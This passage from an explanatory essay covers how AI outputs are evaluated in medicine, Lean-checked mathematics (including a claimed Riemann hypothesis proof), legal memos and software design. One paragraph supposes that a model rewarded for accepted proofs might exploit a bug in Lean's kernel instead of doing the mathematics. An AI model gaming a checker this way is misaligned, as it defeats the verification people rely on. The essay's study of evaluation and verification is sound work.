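| Treatment error, graded by physicians | 57% | 50% | 2,600 |
| Treatment failure, halved | 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
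| Treatment failure, cut by a fifth | 2% | 1.6% | 58,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, cut by a fifth | 0.35% | 0.28% | 335,000 |

A trial that compares expert-graded errors needs far fewer patients than one that compares patient outcomes, because errors are common. Halving the difference in rates between the two groups roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to study deaths and hospital admissions, but decided against it after simulations suggested that it would need more than 100,000 patients.

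Rare harms are hard to rule out for the same reason. If a harm happens to none of n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The expert panel attributed no serious adverse event to the tool among its 4,693 patients, so the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean more than 250 serious harms annually.

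### What outcomes leave out

The results may also arrive after the model has been replaced. MASAI took nearly five years from its first participant to its final paper. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o but appeared in June 2026, when physicians elsewhere were already comparing answers from GPT-5.5. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. A newer model might do better, but perhaps not by much if the main obstacle is how clinicians use the tool. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of 1,000 visits with red alerts.

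A patient's outcome depends on the advice, the clinician's response and the course of the illness, so a disappointing result doesn't show which of them went wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes how physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the same clinics in 2024. They found harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record. In 118 other cases, a risk in the clinician's original notes was gone after the tool's feedback. A trial would average these harms and benefits and might find no effect, but a developer needs to know which advice was harmful.

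Some benefits also appear only after the period a trial measures. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with prompting a check that revealed an infant's heart defect. Without the check, Njeri said, the child "would have just gone home". A trial that measured outcomes at 14 days might well have counted the child as a success despite the missed defect.

Nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a treatment they didn't receive. Randomization solves this for groups, because the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the AI, but it can't grade a single treatment plan. Ordinary medical records are harder to use because they contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors chose, often partly because of how sick the patient was.

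In one of Kaul and Khurshid's examples, a patient's recurrent pancreatitis went away after doctors prescribed ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. When Kaul and Khurshid asked a language model to check answers against the official drug label, it accepted "ineffective" as correct. This is good evidence that a drug label is a poor ground truth, but one recovery is weak evidence that the drug works, so they prefer the answer "effective, with low certainty".

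### When outcomes can replace grades, and who chooses them

Outcomes can replace expert grades when researchers want to know whether one fixed procedure works better than another on average, and the event is clear and common enough to count. MASAI largely fits this description, as does the trial reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), in which software read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients and warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, this was the only randomized trial it covered that found a mortality benefit as its main outcome. The software, which was not a language model, gave one kind of warning, about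 the risk of death, and death was the event the trial counted.

For open-ended advice from models that change every few months, patient outcomes can at best calibrate expert grades. Researchers would collect grades and outcomes for the same visits, check which grades predict how patients fare, and then use those grades to evaluate newer models. This assumes that the relationship between grades and outcomes still holds for the new model, which might make different kinds of mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the grades for their 2,000 reviewed visits along with the patients' outcomes. At a failure rate of about 2%, that sample would contain only around 40 treatment failures, so it could reveal a strong relationship but probably not a weak one.

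Evaluators also have to choose which patient outcome to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more to patients, such as death. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still an open question which outcome should count for a general-purpose tool in primary care, where results for any single disease would not capture its value.

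Choosing the margin involves values as well as medical knowledge. MASAI's 20% margin would have allowed up to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women, and the trial reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Radiologists can estimate both quantities, but the women who attend screening have at least as much right to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

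## Checking mathematics by machine

Researchers can follow up on patients in a trial, but no later event shows that a mathematical proof was right. But if someone writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. The best-known language for this is Lean.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This short one has all of them:

```
import Mathlib

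def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

theorem fermat_is_false : ¬ Fermat :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. The definition looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The code then proves that `Fermat` is false by setting x, y and z to 0 and n to 3, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic.

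A Lean proof can correctly disprove a statement meant to be Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the theorem is true. Lean's ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so if whoever writes the statement forgets to require positive numbers, the proof refutes a different claim. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warns of this slip in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

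A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof by checking it against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust `norm_num` or an AI model that wrote the file. But the kernel checks only the formal version, not whether that version matches what the author meant.

A proof can also start from a false assumption. Lean lets an author declare an axiom without proving it, so someone could declare that 2 + 2 = 5 and derive anything from it. This trick is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried six tricks in tiny files. The list of axioms exposed two and rerunning the kernel exposed a third, but the other three passed every automatic check. In one of those three, a person had to read the file to notice that "2 + 2 = 5" referred to a number system with only one number, where all sums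 are equal.

### Statement fidelity

A formal statement has fidelity if it means the same thing as the original mathematical claim. A person who knows Lean can often judge this easily, especially when the statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, which experts have reviewed. Some statements need definitions and supporting code that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of such material.

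Buzzard's other example is the AI company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and in November he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

That is decent evidence against some mistakes but not others. A slip that makes a true theorem false, like the missing "positive" in the Fermat example, leaves no proof to find, but one that weakens the theorem only makes it easier to prove. In a discussion recorded in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), Lean users complained that an AI benchmark's formal version of a 1961 olympiad problem was weaker than the original, so solving it did not solve the real problem.

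Models can help look for such mismatches. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) mention a model trained to score how well a formal statement matches its source. They think it may reduce reviewers' work, but a high score doesn't establish that the statement and its source mean the same thing.

### OpenAI's October release

The largest test of this division of labor so far began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. They also report that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, meaning a formal statement and a proof that Lean accepts. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

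Buzzard's November 12 count suggests that "complete" was an overstatement. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. If each of the 290 results has its own paper, about 35% of the 722 papers have a formal version of their main theorem.

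There were three withdrawals and 14 repairs in the first four days. A month later, Buzzard still counted three withdrawn papers. None of the three had Lean code, and the cause was a sign error. A kernel would have rejected a proof containing one. Many of the papers had not yet been through the full set of checks that Buzzard recommends, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

The certificates greatly reduce the work left for people. If a Lean expert needed an hour to compare each formal statement with its paper, 250 statements would take about 30 working days. Refereeing 250 proofs at the pace of the First Proof panels would take 325 to 375 working days. The one-hour figure is a guess, and a statement with thousands of lines of new definitions would take far longer.

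### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it determines how evenly the primes are spread out. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

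The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. They followed four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. Is the statement right? It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof.
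2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got identical proof files.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could change a definition or slip in an axiom. Volunteers therefore copied the statement into a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it was the theorem Alpöge had proved. The main file depends only on Lean's three core axioms, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026).
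4. Could the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted it.

The last question became more pressing during 2026, as AI models got very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. A system rewarded for every accepted proof might learn to exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), a programmer who works on Lean, reports not having seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded to this risk by adding checkers that come with their own formal proof of soundness.

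One of these checkers, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to get through the whole Riemann proof, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Claude had also written con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. The result does not depend on con-leche alone, because the official kernel and third-party checkers had accepted the same file, and an undetected error would have to get past all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, explains that the official kernel had also checked the proof that con-leche is sound.

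The Riemann hypothesis is settled, even though nobody can read its proof line by line. First Proof's referees needed more than a day to check about a dozen pages, and at that pace one person would need over a century to check the written version of this proof. Experts had to vet only the statement and the definitions it depends on.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Torres also reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft was in ordinary mathematical prose, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

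Most proofs are still written in prose, and formalizing them can be laborious. Epoch AI gives an example in its announcement of a benchmark of open problems in Lean. An 18-page paper could cite a deep result, but Lean's library did not yet include that result, so the formal version had to derive it from first principles. AI is greatly reducing the work involved in formalization, but for now someone often has to judge the prose proof.

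Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep the structure of a formal proof but not the formal language. A language model first rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary prose. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the reasoning isn't circular. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. Next, it reviews the problems it flagged and decides which ones are serious. The whole process can run several times, and an error found in any run counts against the proof.

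One of the paper's examples shows why this helps. An AI-written solution to an olympiad problem proved that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. Much later, it treated this result as proof that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The error is easy to miss in a long proof, but the module puts the earlier result right next to the step that misuses it.

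Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary model judge that reads the whole proof. Recall is the share of known errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of the errors it reports that match known ones.

| Benchmark | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify: 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems | About 90%, similar to the ordinary judge | Better than the ordinary judge, with 28% fewer false complaints per proof |
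| ArxivMathGradingBench: 100 research papers with 109 known errors | About 60%, somewhat above the ordinary judge | Low, with several unmatched complaints per paper, but better than the ordinary judge |
| FirstProofGradingBench: 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, with 24 errors | 66%, against 54% | 77%, against 76% |

The first two rows use eight runs per proof and a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. The last row uses a single run of the stronger GPT-5.5. Precision on the research papers is probably better than it looks, because the only known errors are those the papers' authors disclosed, so some of the unmatched complaints may be real mistakes that nobody had reported.

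On the First Proof set, the method found about 16 of the 24 errors, compared with 13 for the ordinary judge. A difference of three errors is weak evidence, although the method also did better on the other two sets. The test was also easier than real refereeing in one respect, because Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, so the test provides little evidence of how often the method would reject a good proof.

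### Model graders of proofs

A judge that misses errors gives grades that are too high, and *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured by how much. The benchmark has 272 proof problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. Five models wrote solutions, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them from 0 to 1. Seven models then graded the same solutions using rubrics the experts had refined.

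Four of the seven judges noticeably inflated the scores despite having a good rubric, by up to 0.18 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama failed only 9.8% of the proofs, while the experts failed 32.3%, so Llama must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. These judges are well behind current models, so the size of the inflation is out of date.

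Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and inserted errors designed to lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76, and none of the 20 models agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

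Ospanov and colleagues also found a better way to use a given model as a grader. The model first writes a defense of each of the eight possible grades. It then repeatedly rates how fair these defenses are, concentrating on the grades that look most promising or that it has rated least often. This method's weighted kappa was 26% higher than the previous best method's. A likely reason is that judging a proposed grade, with reasons attached, is easier than coming up with one.

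All these graders look for errors in the solution itself. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, instead test whether a solution helps a model solve closely related problems with known answers. The model sees the solution as a worked example, and the solution's score is the model's average accuracy on those problems. One wrong solution set out correctly what to count but then counted something else, giving 170 instead of 11,504. A model that copies this mistake should get the related problems wrong too.

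The researchers tried this on 70 research-level problems, each with four correct and five incorrect solutions written by models. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, both as an ordinary judge and to solve the related problems:

| | Ordinary judge | Usefulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked solution is correct | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| A correct solution outranks an incorrect one (AUC) | 71.4% | 79.6% |

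Picking one of the nine solutions at random would be right 44% of the time. The usefulness test improves on this, but its first choice was still wrong almost a quarter of the time. It also depends on experts, who received about $600 per problem to write the problem, up to two related ones and the solutions. Every problem had a short final answer that a program could check, so it is unclear how well the test would work for a theorem without one.

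### What correctness leaves out

Even a perfect checker would leave some questions open. As Jiang, Liang and colleagues point out, Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't mean the result is new or important. Lean also doesn't check where an idea came from, so a valid proof passes even if it copies someone's argument without credit. For this reason, First Proof's referees now score attribution separately. A search program can find similar papers, but someone still has to decide whether a similarity comes from borrowing or coincidence.

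Judging importance is harder to automate, because there may be no fact for a machine to discover. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their significance comes from the value people assign to them. Mathematicians used to base much of this judgment on difficulty, presuming that a solution to a notoriously hard problem was worth having. Now that machines can solve hard problems on demand, Braverman thinks mathematicians must decide openly what they care about, and change their minds when they have reason to. A model might learn to predict their choices, but those choices would still be the ground truth.

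In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, objected to how AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that solving them was always a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' race to solve them harms mathematics. This extends the earlier complaint about over-optimization to a whole field. Hard problems were a good measure of progress as long as solving them required people to develop new ideas and explain them to one another.

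Other mathematicians are more welcoming. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled Alpöge's code independently, called the result "an historic moment", and others have discussed what its new ideas could make possible in number theory. The result is useful even before anyone understands it, because many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI to formalize and check his own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are also optimistic about AI, but they fear that a rush to formalize everything would do lasting damage, for example if a bad definition enters a shared library and other people build on it.

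*Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that on November 25 there was still no complete human explanation of the proof. A model could write one and another model could check it for errors, but neither step would show that mathematicians understand the proof better after reading it. The approach of Son and colleagues suggests testing this by having mathematicians read the explanation and then attempt related problems they couldn't solve before. Nobody seems to have tried such a test on people.

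## Judging legal work

Law has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, but a program can check parts of a lawyer's work. Suppose an engineer's contract bars her from joining a competitor for two years, and an AI system advises her in a memo that the ban is unenforceable. The memo below is invented.

| In the memo | How to check it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| In *Harlow v. Denby* (2011), the state's highest court refused to enforce a two-year ban | Look up the case | A program |
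| *Harlow* is still good law | Find later cases and statutes that affect it | A program can list them, but a lawyer may have to decide whether they weaken the point |
| *Harlow* says that bans of more than a year are presumed unreasonable | Read the opinion | A model, with some errors |
| The engineer's situation is like the one in *Harlow* | Compare the facts and anticipate the employer's reply | A lawyer |
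| She can safely take the new job | Weigh the risk of a lawsuit against what the job is worth to her | A lawyer, together with the client |
| Nothing about a statute passed last year | Do the research again | A lawyer |

### Checking the citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well models find bad citations. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, added 300 model-written descriptions of rulings, and gave the models tools for searching case law. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct.

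Some false alarms came from gaps in the data. CourtListener, a free database, lacks some real cases, and weaker models often flagged these missing cases as fake. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a case is still good law. Commercial databases do, so the check in the second row of the table is routine for a lawyer with a subscription but hard for people who represent themselves.

Legal AI used to do much worse on the first row. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that when Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools in 2024, the tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. That figure is now out of date, and it combines invented cases with other mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and counted invented citations separately. The share of citations that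 were invented fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. GPT-5.1 is a year old, so current models may do better or worse.

Even a low rate of invented citations matters in a long document. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the lowest rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document. When Williams wrote in July 2026, a public database had logged 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination, although much of the growth in incidents probably comes from wider use of AI.

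The third row covers whether a real case supports the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. The best were right up to 97% of the time. The models were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction, and worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited. A model had written these claims, with the errors put in deliberately. Real memos also contain subtler overstatements, such as treating a judge's passing remark as part of the ruling, and lawyers can disagree about those.

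Omissions are even harder to catch. Williams points out that a reviewer can find a missing authority only by redoing the work, because nothing in the document shows that it is missing. Model judges had similar trouble catching omissions in medical answers.

### Court rulings as ground truth

A court ruling could in principle test the rest of the memo. If the employer sues and the judge refuses to enforce the ban, the memo was right. But a ruling may take years, and the vast majority of cases settle or end without a published opinion, as Posner and Saran note in *Judge AI* (2026).

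The cases that do produce a ruling are also unusual, because when both sides can see who would win, they have little reason to pay for a trial. Published rulings therefore tend to concern closer questions than a lawyer's everyday advice does, so a benchmark made from them would be a skewed sample. The results might also already be in a model's training data.

One ruling is weak evidence of whether legal advice was good. If memos accurately estimate clients' chance of winning at 70%, about three in ten of those clients should lose, so a single loss doesn't show that the memo was wrong. A different judge might also have decided the same case differently.

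The correct answer to a legal question can change too. In 2011 a United Nations tribunal convicted Momčilo Perišić, the former head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, of aiding war crimes in Bosnia. Its appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that Perišić's support was "specifically directed" toward the crimes. In 2014 the appeals chamber held in another case, *Šainović*, that the law had no such requirement. A memo that correctly stated the requirement in 2013 would have been wrong a year later. Legislatures can also change the correct answer by amending a statute.

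### Lawyers as graders

Most evaluations of legal AI rely on lawyers' judgments rather than court rulings. In February 2025, the company Vals AI published its first comparison of AI tools with lawyers, which covered four vendors (LawNext, 2025). The tools did better than the lawyers at tasks such as summarizing documents. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers did better at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Only one tool took part in the EDGAR task.

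The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, came out in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Three specialized legal products, ChatGPT, and lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI answered the questions. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what wrote it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and form for 10%.

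The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, which Vals AI attributes to their grasp of context and their judgment in combining sources. They tended to give short answers, which lost points for omitting parts of the reference answers, so some of the overall gap may reflect what the firms chose to include in those reference answers.

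The report's other figures are hard to reconcile with these totals. Vals AI says that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. These margins would imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, far more than the reported 5 to 9, so Vals AI presumably calculated them on a different basis. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore make the industry's products look better than they are.

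For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers wrote 500 legal tasks and rubrics with a total of 9,092 criteria for grading the answers. The best model scored 0.50 out of 1 on the full set and 0.37 on the hardest half. The second score is low partly because the researchers built that half from the tasks on which the tested models had done worst. They scored only models, so the results don't show how a good lawyer would do.

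In *PRBench*, which also covers finance, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Experts agreed less on whether an answer met the criteria. Two experts grading the same answers had a kappa of 0.59, or roughly 80% raw agreement if each marked about half of the criteria as met. The best model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.60. But Yang, Chen and colleagues found that lawyers' rubric scores barely separated better legal work from worse, and a model judge that applies such a rubric faithfully will have the same weakness.

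Blind grading matters in law too. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents labeled as written by a human or an AI. On correctness, 35 participants favored the document with the human label, 7 favored the one with the AI label, and 33 had no preference.

In probably the strongest blinded study of 2026, run by a Stanford-led team, 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them (Boing Boing, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of human answers.

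Williams objects that the study measured which answer professors thought better for students, without checking either answer against a known standard. A fluent answer could win despite an error that the professor missed. The 3,000 comparisons also came from only 16 people and covered a single subject. Still, a 75% win rate among blinded specialists is hard to explain away, and the 12% figure is a reason not to treat any one professor's answer as the ground truth.

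Model judges have a mixed record in law. Posner and Saran cite a study in which models' grades for law school exams correlated at up to 0.93 with professors' grades. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded three models' answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam and scored every one higher than the human examiners had. The two results are compatible, because a grader that adds ten points to every exam still correlates perfectly with the original grades. Those extra points don't matter when a professor grades on a curve, which depends only on the order of the exams, but they can pass candidates who should fail a qualifying exam.

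### Federal judges against a language model

Judges may be able to supply a definitive answer where lawyers can't. Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o on an appeal, modeled on Perišić's, that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. Some participants received *Šainović* as the precedent, which supported the conviction, and others received an older decision that pointed toward reversal. In some versions the defendant had expressed deep regret and worked for reconciliation, and in others he had mocked the tribunal and shown no remorse. The experimenters considered this difference legally irrelevant.

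GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction when the precedent supported it. The figures for judges and students are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |

Each figure for the judges is based on only about eight people. GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than the table suggests, since it still upheld about 76% of the convictions when the precedent pointed toward reversal. That wasn't necessarily a legal mistake, because the precedent was persuasive, not binding. In 12 of 14 reruns with other models or settings, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', although sympathy did affect the decisions of a few models.

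In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm, such as pain and disfigurement, in a car accident. Kansas law capped damages for such harm at $250,000, Nebraska law did not, and the judge had to choose which law applied. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges this time, but they seemed to dislike the cap. Only 31% applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases.

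The 52% figure depends on what counts as an error. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's fixed rule, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened, and others had to apply South Dakota's looser standard, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Averaged over the versions of the case, the judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under the rule and 45% under the standard. The experimenters had assumed that the standard called for the law of the state where both parties lived. Posner and Saran aren't certain that it does, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

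The case for treating the model rather than the judges as the reference is that the same law should apply to everyone, whether or not the judge likes them. None of the judges in the first experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so they did not openly defend a different view. Three gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did, though the judges had only an hour.

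The case for the judges is that nobody can write rules that foresee every situation. A judge who departs from a rule to avoid an injustice may help the law develop and keep the public's trust. The dislike of damage caps has some legal support, since 14 state supreme courts have struck them down. Even the defendant's remorse might be relevant, because a judge could take it as evidence about intent.

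Posner and Saran concede that no objective standard can settle who judged better, but they lean toward the judges. They argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, anyone who thinks it was the better judge must also think that students are better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than it seems, because students might be better at applying a precedent in an isolated exercise and worse at the rest of a judge's job.

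What a legal memo should be compared with depends on the client's question. If the engineer wants to know what the law requires, the evaluator should compare the memo with the law. If she wants to know whether she would win, the evaluator should compare it with how judges actually decide, including for reasons they don't state. GPT-4o was poor at predicting judges' decisions. When Posner and Saran asked it how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the war crimes conviction, it said 17 or 18 in every version of the case, missing the effect of sympathy entirely. Training on published opinions might not fix this, because opinions contain only the reasons judges choose to give.

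### What a signature certifies

Courts hold the person who signs an AI-assisted filing responsible for it, so they don't need to settle which standard is right before they accept it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limits and to check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. Supervising lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues and assistants who use AI meet their professional duties.

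New York has a stricter model rule, in effect since June 2026, which individual judges may adopt. It requires anyone filing an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fictitious cases. The signer certifies this review, and a court may sanction a signer who didn't do it. Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, but Liu and colleagues quote a judge's finding that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct."

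A signature identifies who is responsible for a filing, but it isn't evidence that the person checked it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams describes, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification, and one of its lawyers filed invented material anyway. A lawyer who does check may still miss that a case was misread or left out. The absence of a complaint is weak evidence that a filing is correct, because an error usually comes to light only if a judge or the other side looks for it. A developer who used signed filings as examples of correct work would also be training on the errors nobody caught.

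Better evidence would come from measuring how often reviewers accept good output and how often they catch bad output. A firm could plant known errors in drafts, as Liu and colleagues did to test models, and count how many its lawyers find. Opinion 512 allows less checking when earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, but Williams argues that almost no suitable tests exist.

The exception is electronic discovery, in which software searches a fixed collection of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers label a sample to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, and courts have accepted this method for over a decade. It works because some misses are tolerable and labeling a document takes little time. Briefs and memos are harder to evaluate this way, because a single invented case in a brief can be unacceptable however rare such errors are on average,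 and checking a memo thoroughly can take as long as writing it.

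## Judging software architecture

Software architecture consists of the design choices that are hard to reverse: how a system is divided into parts, which parts depend on which, and where the data is stored. Much of an architect's job concerns how difficult the system will be to change later. Anyone can run a program to see whether it works, which isn't possible with a legal memo, but this shows only how the program behaves today.

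### Two designs that pass the same tests

Suppose a company needs a payment system. In the first design, the checkout page, the refund page and 28 other parts of the program each contact the card company directly, and every amount is a plain number of dollars:

```
cardco.charge(card, 20.00)
```

In the second design, all 30 parts go through one payments module, and every amount carries its currency:

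```
payments.charge(customer, Money(20, "USD"))
```

Suppose one design spreads a program's payment code across 30 places, and another keeps it in one module. A test that buys something for $20 and then refunds it will pass with either design. Then the company expands to Germany, where customers pay in euros through a different provider. With the first design, the programmers have to find all 30 places and then spend 15 days updating them, at half a day each. With the second, they change the module in two days.

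If the second design takes three extra days to build and would save 13 days should the company expand, it is worthwhile only if the chance of expansion is above 3/13, or about 23%. An architect who recommends it is therefore forecasting that the company is likely enough to expand, and no test of today's program can check that forecast.

### Assessing a design before anyone builds it

Architects have ways of making such forecasts less haphazard. The best known is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, or ATAM, which Kazman, Klein and Clements of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute described in 2000. A small team of outside evaluators meets the architects and people who will pay for, use and maintain the system. Managers explain the business goals, and the architects explain the design.

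The group then turns the goals into qualities, such as speed, security and ease of change, and writes concrete scenarios for each. "Easy to change" is too vague to check, so the group might specify that the company adds a second payment provider and two programmers finish the work within a week. Participants rate each scenario for importance and difficulty. The architects explain step by step how the design would handle the highest-rated scenarios.

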